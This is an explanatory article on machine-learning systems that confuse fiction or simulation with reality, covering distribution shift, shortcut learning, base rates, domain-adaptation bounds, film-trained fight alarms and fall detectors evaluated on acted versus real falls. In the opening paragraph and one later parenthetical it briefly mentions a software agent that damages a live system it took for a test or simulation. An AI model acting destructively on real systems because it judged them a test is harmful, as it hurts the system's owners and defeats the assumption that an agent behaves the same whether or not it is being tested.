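# When learned systems confuse fiction or simulation with reality: causes, failures and safeguards

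## What it means for a learned system to mistake fiction for reality

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples, many of which do not record real events. Researchers have trained fight detectors on action films, road detectors on images from game engines, and language models on web text that mixes news reports with short stories. These systems then work on real streets, roads and documents. Sometimes the transfer succeeds. When it fails, the result can resemble a person's confusion between fiction and reality, as when a child in costume sets off an alarm or a software agent damages a live system that its model had classed as a test. The literature has no single name for these errors. Vision researchers call them dataset bias or distribution shift, and roboticists describe a reality gap between simulator and world, but the underlying statistical problem is largely the same.

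A town that wants its street cameras to raise an alarm when a fight breaks out might get software trained on film clips, because footage of real street fights is hard to find and films are full of fights. This shortage of real footage is common. Transport for London wanted to detect aggression in a trial of AI on its cameras but could not, partly because it lacked training data. According to Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers* (2024), the system instead issued an alert when people raised their arms. *An Overview of Violence Detection Techniques* (2022), a review of the field, describes the mainstream datasets as extracts from sport or films that hardly resemble real surveillance.

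### From examples to a predictor

The supplier starts with short clips. Each clip x is an array of numbers and has a label y, which is 1 for a fight and 0 for no fight. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent design of this sort. The software takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a clip, resizes each to 224 by 224 pixels and passes them through a neural network. The network estimates p(y = violence | x), the probability of violence given the clip. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system records the segment.

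Training sets the network's internal parameters. A loss function scores each output against the label, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters, batch after batch, to bring down the average loss over the training examples. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, calls this average the empirical risk. It stands in for the expected loss over the whole population from which the examples came. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, write that expected loss, for a classifier f and a loss L of 1 for each error and 0 otherwise, as

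R = ∫ L(y, f(x)) p(x, y) dx dy

which is simply the probability of a wrong answer. Everything hangs on the p(x, y) in the formula. This is the training distribution, the population of examples, with their frequencies, from which the system learned. The deployment distribution, written q here, is the population of inputs that the system meets in use. For the town, p consists of film scenes and q of whatever passes in front of the cameras. The training procedure makes no reference to q.

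*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network as a decision rule from inputs to outputs. Ordinary classifier training can settle on any feature that separates the classes in the data, and the resulting system has "no notion of how realistic examples typically look like". The alarm therefore has no beliefs about what is real. It "mistakes" a film scene for an event in the sense that it gives both the same output, when the town needs that output only for the event.

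### Three kinds of distribution shift

Any difference between p and q counts as distribution shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that researchers used the same terms for incompatible conditions, and proposed definitions that specify which part of the distribution changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same: p(x) ≠ q(x), but p(y | x) = q(y | x). The textbook example is a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons of them. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the training data contained no cartoons.

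Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call "prior probability shift", means that the classes change in frequency while each class looks the same as before. In symbols, p(y) ≠ q(y) but p(x | y) = q(x | y). For example, when a disease spreads, its symptoms stay the same, but a diagnostic program should assign it a higher probability when a patient has those symptoms.

Concept shift is a change in the right answer for the same input, so p(y | x) ≠ q(y | x) even though p(x) = q(x). Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so a translation system that is correct in one state can be wrong in another.

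The move from film to street fits none of these neatly. The pictures change, fights become far rarer, and if the town wants no alarm for actors, the right answer for a given picture changes too. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list the case in which p(x) and p(y | x) change together, but set it aside as too hard for anyone to solve at the time.

Concept shift compares the answer in training with the answer in use for the same input. But a street camera produces images that occur in no film, and the training distribution defines no answer for those inputs, so the comparison can take any value. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) formalizes this problem and addresses it by pairing training inputs with deployment inputs and comparing the labels within pairs. It chooses the pairing that moves one distribution onto the other over the least total distance.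 Most of the weight falls on pairs that are close together, so the result is well defined even where the two populations do not overlap, and one can estimate it from labelled samples of both. Whether a film punch is close to a street punch still depends on how one measures distance between clips.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those the system learned from. The network still returns a number for such a clip, and that number may well be close to 0 or 1.

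### Scene status

What the training data lack is a variable. Let S stand for scene status: whether an input shows a real event or a depiction of one, where a depiction may be acted, rendered, generated, written as fiction or simulated. Now let y = 1 mean "this deserves an alarm". The right response depends on p(y | x, S), since the same punch calls for help in one case and for nothing in the other. But if the training data do not record S, the most that the network can learn from them is

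p(y | x) = Σₛ p(y | x, s) p(s | x)

This is an average over scene statuses. The weights p(s | x) reflect how often training clips that look like x showed real or depicted scenes. On the street, the weights are q(s | x), which may differ from p(s | x).

Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, analyse this structure in general. Their example is a pair of hospitals whose patients come from different social groups, but the algebra carries over to films. When the frequency of a hidden group changes, neither the covariate-shift assumption nor the label-shift assumption holds, and a correction built on either leaves an error that no amount of data removes. With only two statuses, and as long as the right answer for a given clip and status is the same in training and in use, their expression for the error of the unadjusted predictor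 reduces to a product:

p(y=1 | x) − q(y=1 | x) = [p(y=1 | x, real) − p(y=1 | x, depiction)] × [p(real | x) − q(real | x)]

The first bracket measures how much the answer depends on whether a scene is real or depicted. It is zero for a tool that finds fight scenes in a video archive, so that tool can ignore the distinction without harm. For the town's alarm, it is close to one. The second bracket measures how much the mix of real and depicted scenes has changed among clips that look alike.

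Suppose eight in ten training clips of two men grappling under a street lamp came from rehearsals and were labelled 0. The network's output for such a clip will settle near 0.2. If nine in ten such scenes in the town are real, the output should be 0.9, and with a threshold of 0.5 the alarm stays silent. If the mixes were swapped, so that nine in ten of the training clips were real and eight in ten of the scenes in the town were rehearsals, the alarm would go off at every such rehearsal.

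Training can fix this problem only where the image shows whether a scene is staged or real. If a boom microphone hangs into the frame, p(s | x) is near 0 or 1, the average reduces to a single term, and a network with suitable examples of staged and real scenes could learn to respond correctly. If a staged brawl on the pavement looks exactly like a real one, no training on pixels will separate them, and the town needs other information, such as a list of filming permits.

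Alabdulmohsin and colleagues offer a correction that reweights each group's contribution by q(s)/p(s), the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in training. It can work even when group membership wasn't recorded, provided the training data include certain auxiliary variables, among them a noisy proxy for membership. However, every group that appears in use must also have appeared in training. If a supplier trained only on film clips, p(real) = 0, so the weight for real footage can't be computed.

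The labels are a separate obstacle, and in practice perhaps the larger one. People who label film clips are asked what the clip shows, so they mark an actor's punch as a fight. In such data p(y=1 | x, depiction) is 1, but the town wants it to be 0. Recording S would not help unless someone also changed the labels.

### Three failures

Suppose the town switches the alarm on, and it goes off when drama students rehearse a brawl in the main square. The alarm has treated a depiction as real, and given its labels, training rewarded this output.

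Something close to this happened in Florida on 9 December 2025, when police rushed to Lawton Chiles Middle School after a weapons-detection system made by ZeroEyes mistook a pupil's clarinet for a gun. News 6 (2025), in *Why AI and a student with a clarinet put a Seminole County school on lockdown*, reported from the police file that the boy wore camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day and held the instrument "in the position of a shouldered rifle". A report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, adds that he had come as a military character from the Christmas film *Red One*. There were two errors, one about the object and one about scene status. A better gun detector would have avoided the first, but it would not have prevented the second if the boy had carried a convincing toy rifle. ZeroEyes employs people with military or police experience to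 review what the software flags, and its co-founder said that the image strongly resembled a shooter about to act. The picture alone may therefore not have been enough for either people or software to determine scene status.

After enough complaints the town's supplier collects rehearsals, play fights and stage combat, labels them all 0 and trains again. A few weeks later two men fight in earnest outside a bar, in a way that resembles the new clips, and the alarm stays silent. Here a real event has received the treatment due to fiction. The cause is the same averaging over S, with the sign of the error reversed, and for a safety alarm the consequences are probably worse. (An agent that treats a live computer network as a simulation fails in this direction too.)

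In the last failure, the alarm misses a real fight because it learned something that holds only in films. Scene status plays no part in this, since the fight is not staged and the town has no interest in telling actors from brawlers. The Movies dataset, also known as Peliculas, shows how easily this could happen. It has 200 clips, half of them fights taken from films. *Learning to Detect Violent Videos using Convolutional Long Short-Term Memory* (2017) gives other action-recognition datasets as the source of the 100 non-fights, and *Vision-based Fight Detection from Surveillance Cameras* (2020) mentions football games among them. Source and label therefore coincide almost perfectly, so a network could score near the top by telling film footage from other footage, without learning anything about fighting. Insofar as the non-fights are genuine recordings, it would also have learned the reverse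 of what the town needs, since acted scenes are labelled 1 and real ones 0.

*Detection of Fights in Videos* (2022) reports accuracy of close to 100% on this collection and a similar one of ice-hockey fights, and describes both as easy. The score does not show which rule the networks learned. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned position rather than shape. They call a feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, a shortcut. They also cite a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, in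 one case by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. The fight alarm could similarly rely on film grain or studio lighting instead of the fighting itself.

Training on images from a game engine can cause the same failure. The textbook chapter describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on such images. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed disastrously in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture, which nobody would describe as mistaking a game for a road.

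Poor results on real footage are not enough to show that a system has confused fiction with reality. Coşkun and colleagues trained their networks on Real-Life Violence Situations, which, as *CUE-Net* (2024) notes, mixes surveillance footage, films and other recordings. The networks reached 96 to 97% on held-out clips from that dataset but only 60 to 62% on RWF-2000, a balanced set of real surveillance clips where chance is 50%. The films need not be the cause, because the same networks got only 64 to 67% on RWF-2000 when trained instead on SCVD, a set of CCTV-style footage. Coşkun and colleagues point to differences between datasets in viewpoint, lighting, compression and labelling conventions, which evidently can produce a drop of roughly that size on their own. Measuring the effect of fiction would require comparing real and staged fights filmed with the same camera on the same street.

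## How film, games and staged recordings differ from real events

Feature films differ from street footage in acting, choice of events, camera work, editing, added sound, body movement, and what the labels refer to. These differences affect different parts of the training distribution, so a correction that works for one can fail for another.

### Selection of events

Screenwriters pick events for drama, which changes how often each kind of event appears. In *Depiction of Resuscitation on Medical Dramas*, Bitter, Patel and Hinyard (2021) watched all 123 episodes from two seasons of three American series and recorded 106 attempts to revive a patient whose heart had stopped. Injuries caused 55.7% of these arrests, compared with less than 3% in two European registries. For a program that sorts arrests into injury and illness, this difference in class frequencies is label shift.

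The cases within each class also differ between screen and reality, so this is not pure label shift. Patients aged 65 or over made up 8.5% of cardiac arrests from illness on screen but 51.1% in an American registry. For a program that predicts survival, the change would be closer to concept shift, because 32% of characters survived an arrest from illness without severe disability, compared with 6.9% of real patients. Bitter and colleagues compared raw rates, so the characters' youth may explain part of that gap. *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Brazilian medical television shows* also found higher survival on screen for arrests in hospital, at 43.3% compared with 17.4% in reality.

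Researchers also change the proportion of violent scenes when they assemble datasets. The ice-hockey collection has 500 fights and 500 non-fights. XD-Violence, a much larger set taken from 91 films and from YouTube, has 2,405 violent videos and 2,349 non-violent ones (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Not only Look, but also Listen*). *An Overview of Violence Detection Techniques* points out that violence is extremely rare in continuous surveillance footage, so both collections introduce a large label shift, meaning that their share of violent examples is much higher than in such footage.

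### Acting

Actors change what a class looks or sounds like, p(x | y), and the best evidence comes from speech. For *Encoding Conditions Affect Recognition of Vocally Expressed Emotions Across Cultures* (2013), Jürgens, Drolet and colleagues had professional actors re-enact emotional utterances from German radio archives. The 120 listeners, from Germany, Romania and Indonesia, told acted from spontaneous speech only 58.73% of the time. Yet they recognised anger more accurately when it was acted and sadness more accurately when it was authentic.

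*Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice* reports that acted speech had a more variable melody than authentic speech, whether or not the speakers were professionals. Variable pitch usually accompanies aroused emotions such as anger, and flatter pitch accompanies sadness. A system trained on actors might therefore associate anger with too much pitch variation, and rate a truly angry caller as calmer than he is. The shift in this feature is conceptual because the same amount of pitch variation goes with different emotions in acted and authentic speech. If actors only produced loud, clear examples of cues that keep their meaning, the shift would be covariate and much less harmful.

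Researchers still disagree about how much acting distorts emotion. The study of acting experience did not support the view that acted expressions are necessarily caricatures. *The Mirror to Our Soul* (Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger, 2017) compared 1,877 voice clips from 23 datasets and found acoustic differences between posed and spontaneous expressions. But intense spontaneous expressions conveyed distinct emotions about as well as posed ones had in earlier work, so some of the apparent effect of acting may come from actors portraying strong feelings more often.

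Dhamyal, Memon and colleagues (2019), in *The phonetic bases of vocal expressed emotion*, are more sceptical of acted data. They trained the same kind of network on acted and natural speech and examined which speech sounds it weighted most heavily in each. The sounds differed significantly for all four emotions, with more vowels in acted speech and more consonants such as "t" and "f" in natural speech. Their acted data came from ten speakers and their natural data from podcasts and television, so recording conditions and speakers may account for some of the difference. Stage combat presumably differs from real fighting in a comparable way, if only because performers have to avoid hitting each other.

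### Camera, sound and physics

Film crews place cameras where the action is easiest to follow, while street cameras go wherever they can be mounted. This affects the image less than one might expect, at least in early cinema. In *Inferring Cinematic Aesthetic Biases from the Statistics of Early Movies*, Grzywacz and Grzywacz (2025) compared 41 clips from fiction films of 1903 to 1912 with 17 clips of everyday life that they shot on a phone. The two groups differed in how smoothly brightness changed over time, but not in symmetry, balance or image complexity. Old film stock and hand-cranked cameras make such comparisons hard to interpret.

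Later films differ more from fixed-camera footage. *The evolution of pace in popular movies* treats shot duration, motion and brightness as the main dimensions of style in 180 films released between 1930 and 2015. According to *Temporal fractals in movies and mind*, shots came to have more motion and became darker between 1935 and 2010, and frames became less cluttered. Street camera footage has no cuts, and its background hasn't been cleared for filming. These differences are covariate shift, since a real punch should trigger an alarm from any angle.

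Sound can be an extreme case of covariate shift, because film studios add the sound of blows and music after the shoot, while many surveillance recordings have no sound at all. If the music swells whenever a fight starts, a network can learn to recognise the music instead of the fight. Wu and colleagues combine sound with pictures because an explosion may be audible when the image is blurred. They also warn that quite a few videos in two earlier datasets are silent or have only background music, which they consider useless or even harmful for training a system that uses both.

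Films and simulators also depart from real physics. In a film, a man may fly across a table after a punch that never touched him. This is another covariate shift for a fight detector, but a system that predicts what happens next would face concept shift, because the same punch has a different outcome in real life. Simulators tend to be too simple. Acuna, Philion and Fidler (2021) note in *Towards Optimal Strategies for Training Self-Driving Perception Models in Simulation* that simulated sensors do not reproduce real ones perfectly, and that the interaction between sensors and materials is hard to model. Whoever runs a simulator also decides how many cars appear and where, which can introduce label shift.

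### Labels that name what is depicted

XD-Violence applies the same six labels (abuse, car accident, explosion, fighting, riot and shooting) to films, cartoons, games and surveillance footage. Wu and colleagues start from the World Health Organization's definition of violence, which requires an intentional use of force that causes or is likely to cause harm. A pulled punch does not meet this definition, but the dataset still labels a film fight as fighting. They intend the dataset for both surveillance and screening online video. The label suits screening, but it causes concept shift in a street alarm, where a staged fight should not count as fighting.

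This kind of mislabelling behaves quite differently from carelessness. Suppose annotators flip each label at random with probability r. A network that fits the flipped labels perfectly will output

r + (1 − 2r) p(y=1 | x)

instead of p(y=1 | x). With r = 0.1, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and a true 0.1 becomes 0.18. The scores move towards the middle, but as long as r is below one half, each stays on the same side of 0.5, so the decisions do not change. A real network with limited data may still memorise some of the wrong labels, and more data or more annotators will help. Wu and colleagues use the second remedy on their test videos, where several people mark the start and end of each violent event and the dataset records the average.

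Averaging annotators' labels does not remove a systematic error. Ten annotators who watch a staged fight in a film will all label it "fighting", and their agreement makes the label look reliable. Training on more film clips labeled this way only increases the network's confidence in the wrong label.

XD-Violence has a second systematic error, which its designers accepted to save labour. Its training labels apply to whole videos, so the calm minutes of a violent film are also labelled "violent". Their training method allows for this by treating each video as a bag of short snippets and learning which snippets account for the label. It can do so because non-violent videos provide examples of calm with the opposite label. If every fight has the same label, whether acted or real, the labels provide no such contrast for learning to tell the two apart.

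### How a network picks up a shortcut

Film has many features that can lower a fight-detection network's average loss without showing any fighting, such as cuts. Suppose that editors cut fights quickly, so that 80% of fight clips contain a cut but only 10% of calm ones do. Nearly every pixel changes at a cut, so a crude comparison of sampled frames can detect it. Recognising a punch is much harder because the network must follow limbs through a moving crowd. Early in training, then, the parameters that respond to frame differences probably reduce the loss fastest. Once the loss is low, the remaining examples produce only small adjustments, and the network may never learn much about limbs.

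If 80% of the fight clips in a detector's training data contain a cut and only 10% of the other clips do, a cut multiplies the odds of a fight by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and the absence of a cut multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. This assumes the detector treats cuts as independent of its other evidence. Street camera footage has no cuts, so the detector lowers its score for every clip, including those of real fights. A clip that would otherwise have scored 0.5 scores 0.18, and the alarm doesn't sound.

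Camera movement can cause the opposite error. If operators hold the camera by hand for fights and use a tripod for conversations, the system can learn to associate movement of the whole picture with fights, and a camera shaking in the wind may set off the alarm. *An Overview of Violence Detection Techniques* reports that fights in the Movies dataset are easy to detect because the camera hardly moves, presumably since any large movement in the picture then comes from people. If colourists darken fights during colour grading, the adjustment of colour and brightness after shooting, the system may also flag ordinary scenes at dusk. A careless supplier could create the same problem by taking fights from recent films and calm scenes from older, brighter ones.

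In terms of distribution shift, a shortcut is concept shift in a single feature. The probability of a fight given a camera cut differs between films and street footage, even if the correct label for a complete clip stays the same. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives a small example with two features. Each separates the training classes perfectly and has the same distribution in training and in use. Only one still predicts the label in use, and unlabelled deployment data cannot be used to tell which one to rely on.

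The direct remedy is to break the correlation between setting and violence in the training data. Wu and colleagues collected many non-violent videos with the same kind of background as the violent ones, so that a network could not classify the place instead of the event. However, their violent films supplied both violent and non-violent clips, while their non-violent films supplied only non-violent clips, so anything that marks a film as a romantic comedy probably still predicts the non-violent label.

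### The base rate

Give the town an alarm with no shortcuts and good test results. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning that it catches nine fights in ten, and it goes off for 1% of clips without a fight. The share of its alarms that are correct depends on the base rate π, the proportion of clips that contain a fight:

share correct = 0.9π / [0.9π + 0.01(1 − π)]

If a detector flags 90% of fights and 1% of other clips, about 99% of its alarms are correct (0.45/0.455) in a test set where half the clips are fights. If one clip in 10,000 is a fight, a million clips contain 100 fights, and the same detector catches 90 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 clips, so about 0.9% of its alarms are correct.

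Even one fight clip in 10,000 is too high an estimate. A camera whose footage is split into five-second clips produces 17,280 a day, so at this base rate every camera would record nearly two fight clips a day. With a 1% false-positive rate, each camera would also raise about 173 false alarms a day. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

The scores need correcting as well. A system is calibrated if, among the clips to which it gives a score of 0.99, 99 in 100 are fights. That holds only at the base rate of the data used for calibration, and *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even an ideal classifier needs an adjustment when the classes change in frequency. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive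 the correction from Bayes' theorem: multiply the probability of each class by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. With two classes this is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. The prior odds were 1 to 1 in the balanced training set and are 1 to 9,999 on the street. The new odds are therefore 99/9,999, or 1 to 101, and the corrected score is about 0.01. The original score would have to be 0.9999 for the corrected score to be 0.5.

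Classifiers often give over-confident scores, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes, and need calibration before the correction. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that this method leaves a systematic bias, in that the average prediction does not match the true class proportions.

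The town may also not know its base rate. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. Their method corrects the scores with a guessed rate, uses the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They tested it on artificial data with a network trained on equal numbers of examples from each class. When the true share of one class was 10%, the method estimated it at 14.7% on average, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true share. That error of nearly five percentage points did little harm, but on a street with one fight in 10,000 clips, the same error would make the estimate several hundred times too high.

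All of this assumes pure label shift. Fights and calm scenes on the street must look like those in the training data, or the 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate will not carry over. Saerens and colleagues require training examples to be chosen by class alone, not by appearance, but nobody chooses film scenes that way. The formula doesn't account for differences such as rain on the lens. If rain raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 5%, the share of alarms that are correct falls to about 0.2%.

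### A bound on the error in use

A more general result makes no assumption about the kind of shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the training distribution together with its correct labels the source domain S, and the deployment distribution with its labels the target domain T. For every classifier h in a set H, such as all the networks of a given design, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

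ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + 4√[(2v log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

The left side is the error rate on the street. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the error rate on film. Training reduces this error, and an ordinary test measures it.

The second term measures how different the film clips are from the street clips. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on film clips and at some rate on street clips. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair, measured here on samples of unlabelled clips. This gap matters because h and the best available classifier are one such pair, so if they seldom disagree on film clips and d is small, they also seldom disagree on street clips.

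Ben-David and colleagues show how to calculate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell source clips from target clips. If the sum of its two error rates is e, the divergence is 2(1 − e). This is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it separates the clips perfectly. Film and surveillance footage differ in so many ways that near-perfect separation seems likely. The bound on target error includes half the divergence, so perfect separation makes the bound at least 1, which rules out no error rate. A bound that high doesn't predict failure either, since the true error can be far below it.

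The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating d from finite samples. It contains m, the number of unlabelled clips from each domain, and v, the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns of labels the classifiers in H can fit. For large networks, this term falls below 1 only when m is many times larger than v, so in practice the formula is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for calculating values.

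The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H can reach on both domains. Because of this term, a small measured difference does not guarantee transfer. For example, every film clip might show two actors grappling and be labelled 1, while every street clip shows a rehearsal that looks exactly the same and should be labelled 0. The divergence would be zero and the error on film could be zero, but a classifier that got every film clip right would get every street clip wrong, and λ would be 1. Comparing unlabelled images would never reveal this problem.

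Engineers can make matters worse by forcing the difference to be small. A popular family of methods trains a network to make its representations of source and target inputs indistinguishable. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example of how this can fail. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and labelled 1 above −½ and 0 otherwise. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and labelled 1 below 1½ and 0 otherwise. A rule that assigns 1 between −½ and 1½ and 0 elsewhere classifies every input correctly. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes the two sets match perfectly, since both now fill the interval from 0 to 1. But the source label is now 1 in the upper half of that interval, while the target label is 1 in the lower half. Any classifier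 applied to the shifted inputs has error rates on the two domains that add up to exactly 1, so reducing its error on the source increases its error on the target by the same amount.

The difference in base rates causes a similar conflict. If film and street representations have identical distributions, the alarm must go off equally often for both. But half of the film clips show fights, compared with one in 10,000 street clips, so the error rates on film and street clips must add up to at least 0.4999. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind for mismatched label frequencies. This is why Acuna and colleagues adjust where cars appear in their simulator before aligning its images with real ones.

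*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly concludes that adaptation is impossible without overlap between the domains or some further assumption. For the town, the key assumption is that λ is small. Checking this requires labelled clips from the street, and with enough of them the town can measure the alarm's error there directly.

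## Detectors trained on acted and staged events

Measuring how much accuracy a detector loses by training on staged events requires acted and real examples of the same kind of event. Research on falls among older people comes closest to providing both. For years engineers built fall alarms from the movements of young volunteers who dropped onto mats, and later they tested the alarms on a small number of real falls. Similar comparisons exist for emotional speech and fights, but those acted and real recordings differ in many ways besides the acting.

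### Fall alarms and real falls

A typical fall alarm reads an accelerometer worn at the waist. It combines the acceleration along three axes into one magnitude, √(aₓ² + a_y² + a_z²), which is 1 g when the wearer stands still. During a fall this value dips, because the body is briefly nearly weightless, then rises sharply at impact. The simplest algorithms raise an alarm when the peak passes a threshold. More complex ones also check for the dip, the speed of descent or a lying posture afterwards.

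Engineers set these thresholds on acted falls because real ones are hard to record. In *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012) estimated that capturing 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of recording. They had recordings of 32, mostly from patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that causes frequent falls. After discarding three that exceeded the sensor's range, they ran 13 published algorithms on the other 29.

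Bagalà and colleagues tested 13 fall-detection algorithms on real falls and measured an average sensitivity (the share of falls detected) of 57.0% and an average specificity (the share of other movements that did not set off the alarm) of 83.0%. The same algorithms had averaged 91% and 99% on acted falls in the original studies, according to *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018).

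Both averages combine two groups of algorithms with very different results. For two of the algorithms, the designers recommend setting the threshold so that every fall in the database passes it. Bagalà and colleagues did this, which guaranteed that these two would detect all 29 falls, but they also flagged more than 80% of the active minutes in which nobody fell. The other eleven detected only 49% of the falls on average, with a specificity of about 95%. Their main problem was therefore missed falls, although false alarms in 5% of active minutes would also annoy anyone who wore the device all day.

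One of the two tuned algorithms shows why a better threshold would not have solved the problem. Its designers had set the threshold at 3.52 g using acted falls onto crash mats. The gentlest real fall peaked at only 1.79 g, and lowering the threshold to that level caused between 22 and 85 false alarms a day for three patients. A peak of 2 g always came from an everyday movement in the laboratory but could also come from a fall in the patients' recordings, which is concept shift in that one feature.

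The volunteers had expected to fall and had landed on mats. Of the 32 real falls, four ended on a bed or sofa, and in four others the patient struck a wall or locker before reaching the floor. Such falls have a weak impact. Some patients landed on their knees or buttocks, or against a table, and so failed the check for a lying posture. In one family of eight algorithms, sensitivity tended to decline as the designers added checks, because each check adds an assumption about what a fall looks like. Even the best of the 13 algorithms, which had scored 100% on both measures with 240 acted falls, detected 24 of the 29 real ones and raised about five false alarms a day.

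Commercial fall detectors have also performed poorly on real falls. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues, 2020) cites a wearable detector whose manufacturer reported about 94% sensitivity on simulated falls. When other researchers gave it to 18 people, it detected 25% of their real falls. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* (Aziz, Klenk and colleagues, 2017) reports that a pendant for nursing homes detected 17 of 89 falls in six months, and that 111 of its 128 alarms were false.

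### How much of the loss comes from acting

The volunteers in the original studies were mostly young and healthy, while the patients were older and ill, and the sensors differed too. Any of these differences could lower the scores even if nobody had acted. Two later results suggest that such effects can be very large.

One algorithm had detected 80% of real falls in an earlier test, with 0.049 false alarms an hour. When Palmerini and colleagues applied it to 143 falls from FARSEEING, a European collection of real falls, it detected 30.1% of them and raised 0.82 false alarms an hour. Both tests used real falls, so acting cannot explain this drop, which is larger than the average drop in the 2012 comparison.

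The other result comes from *Fusing Biomechanical and Spatio-Temporal Features for Fall Prediction* (2025), which tests a network first on people whose movements were in its training data and then on new people. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, was 89.05% for the people in the training data and 35.90% for the new people. The paper attributes part of its difficulty to the field's use of healthy "stunt actors". That may be right, but the drop between the two scores doesn't show it, because the comparison is between familiar and new people rather than acted and real falls.

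The gap between 91% and 57% is therefore better attributed to the whole move from laboratory to patients than to acting alone. Some of it does come from the staging, though, because the volunteers hardly ever performed the kind of low-impact falls that were missed. The same failure has recurred with newer methods. *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (2026) includes a model that relies on the absolute force of the impact, a quantity that means the same thing in every dataset. After training on simulated falls, it systematically missed real falls with a weaker impact. The other methods in that comparison had learned the shape of the simulated signals, and they lost sensitivity when real falls had a different shape. The result rests on a single set of real falls, but it agrees with what Bagalà and colleagues found 14 years earlier.

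### Falls staged from footage of real ones

Volunteers might perform more realistic falls if they were given better instructions. Aziz and colleagues had video of real falls in long-term care homes. About 48% of these happened while the person was walking, whereas volunteers in earlier laboratory work had usually fallen from a standing position. The most common cause, at 41%, was a badly judged shift of body weight. The researchers showed clips to ten young adults and had them imitate seven kinds of fall. The volunteers also performed five kinds of near-fall, in which they lost their balance and recovered it, and eight everyday activities. Each volunteer performed every movement three times, which gave 210 falls and 390 other movements.

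They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two classes, on these recordings. Its input was six numbers, the mean and variance of the acceleration along each axis over 2.5 seconds. They tested it on older adults in a Canadian care home and on patients at the Stuttgart hospital that some of the 2012 researchers came from. It detected 8 of 10 real falls, and both misses came from the same patient. Specificity was 99.9%, with 0.05 false alarms an hour in Canada and 0.15 in Stuttgart, or roughly one to four a day.

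Eight out of ten is about the same as the best older algorithm's 24 out of 29. With so few falls, the 95% confidence interval for the new detector runs from 44% to 97%, so the test can't establish whether it was better or worse. The test does show that a detector trained entirely on acted falls can work on real ones, with a false-alarm rate somewhat below that of the best older algorithm. Aziz and colleagues credit both the machine-learning method and the realistic staging, but they did not train the same classifier on conventional staged falls, so their result can't show how much each contributed.

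Yu, Jang and Xiong (2021), in *A Large-Scale Open Motion Dataset (KFall) and Benchmark Algorithms*, tested three algorithms on a harder task, detecting a fall before the body hits the ground so that an airbag can inflate in time. The 32 volunteers, all young men, copied 15 kinds of fall from instruction videos, landing on a mattress 15 cm thick. The best algorithm, a neural network, detected 441 of 444 acted falls by people outside the training set and wrongly flagged 5 of 507 everyday movements. It also detected 14 of 15 real falls from FARSEEING, on average about 0.4 seconds before impact. However, it raised a false alarm in 4 of the 15 stretches of ordinary activity before those falls, so specificity dropped from 99% to 73%.

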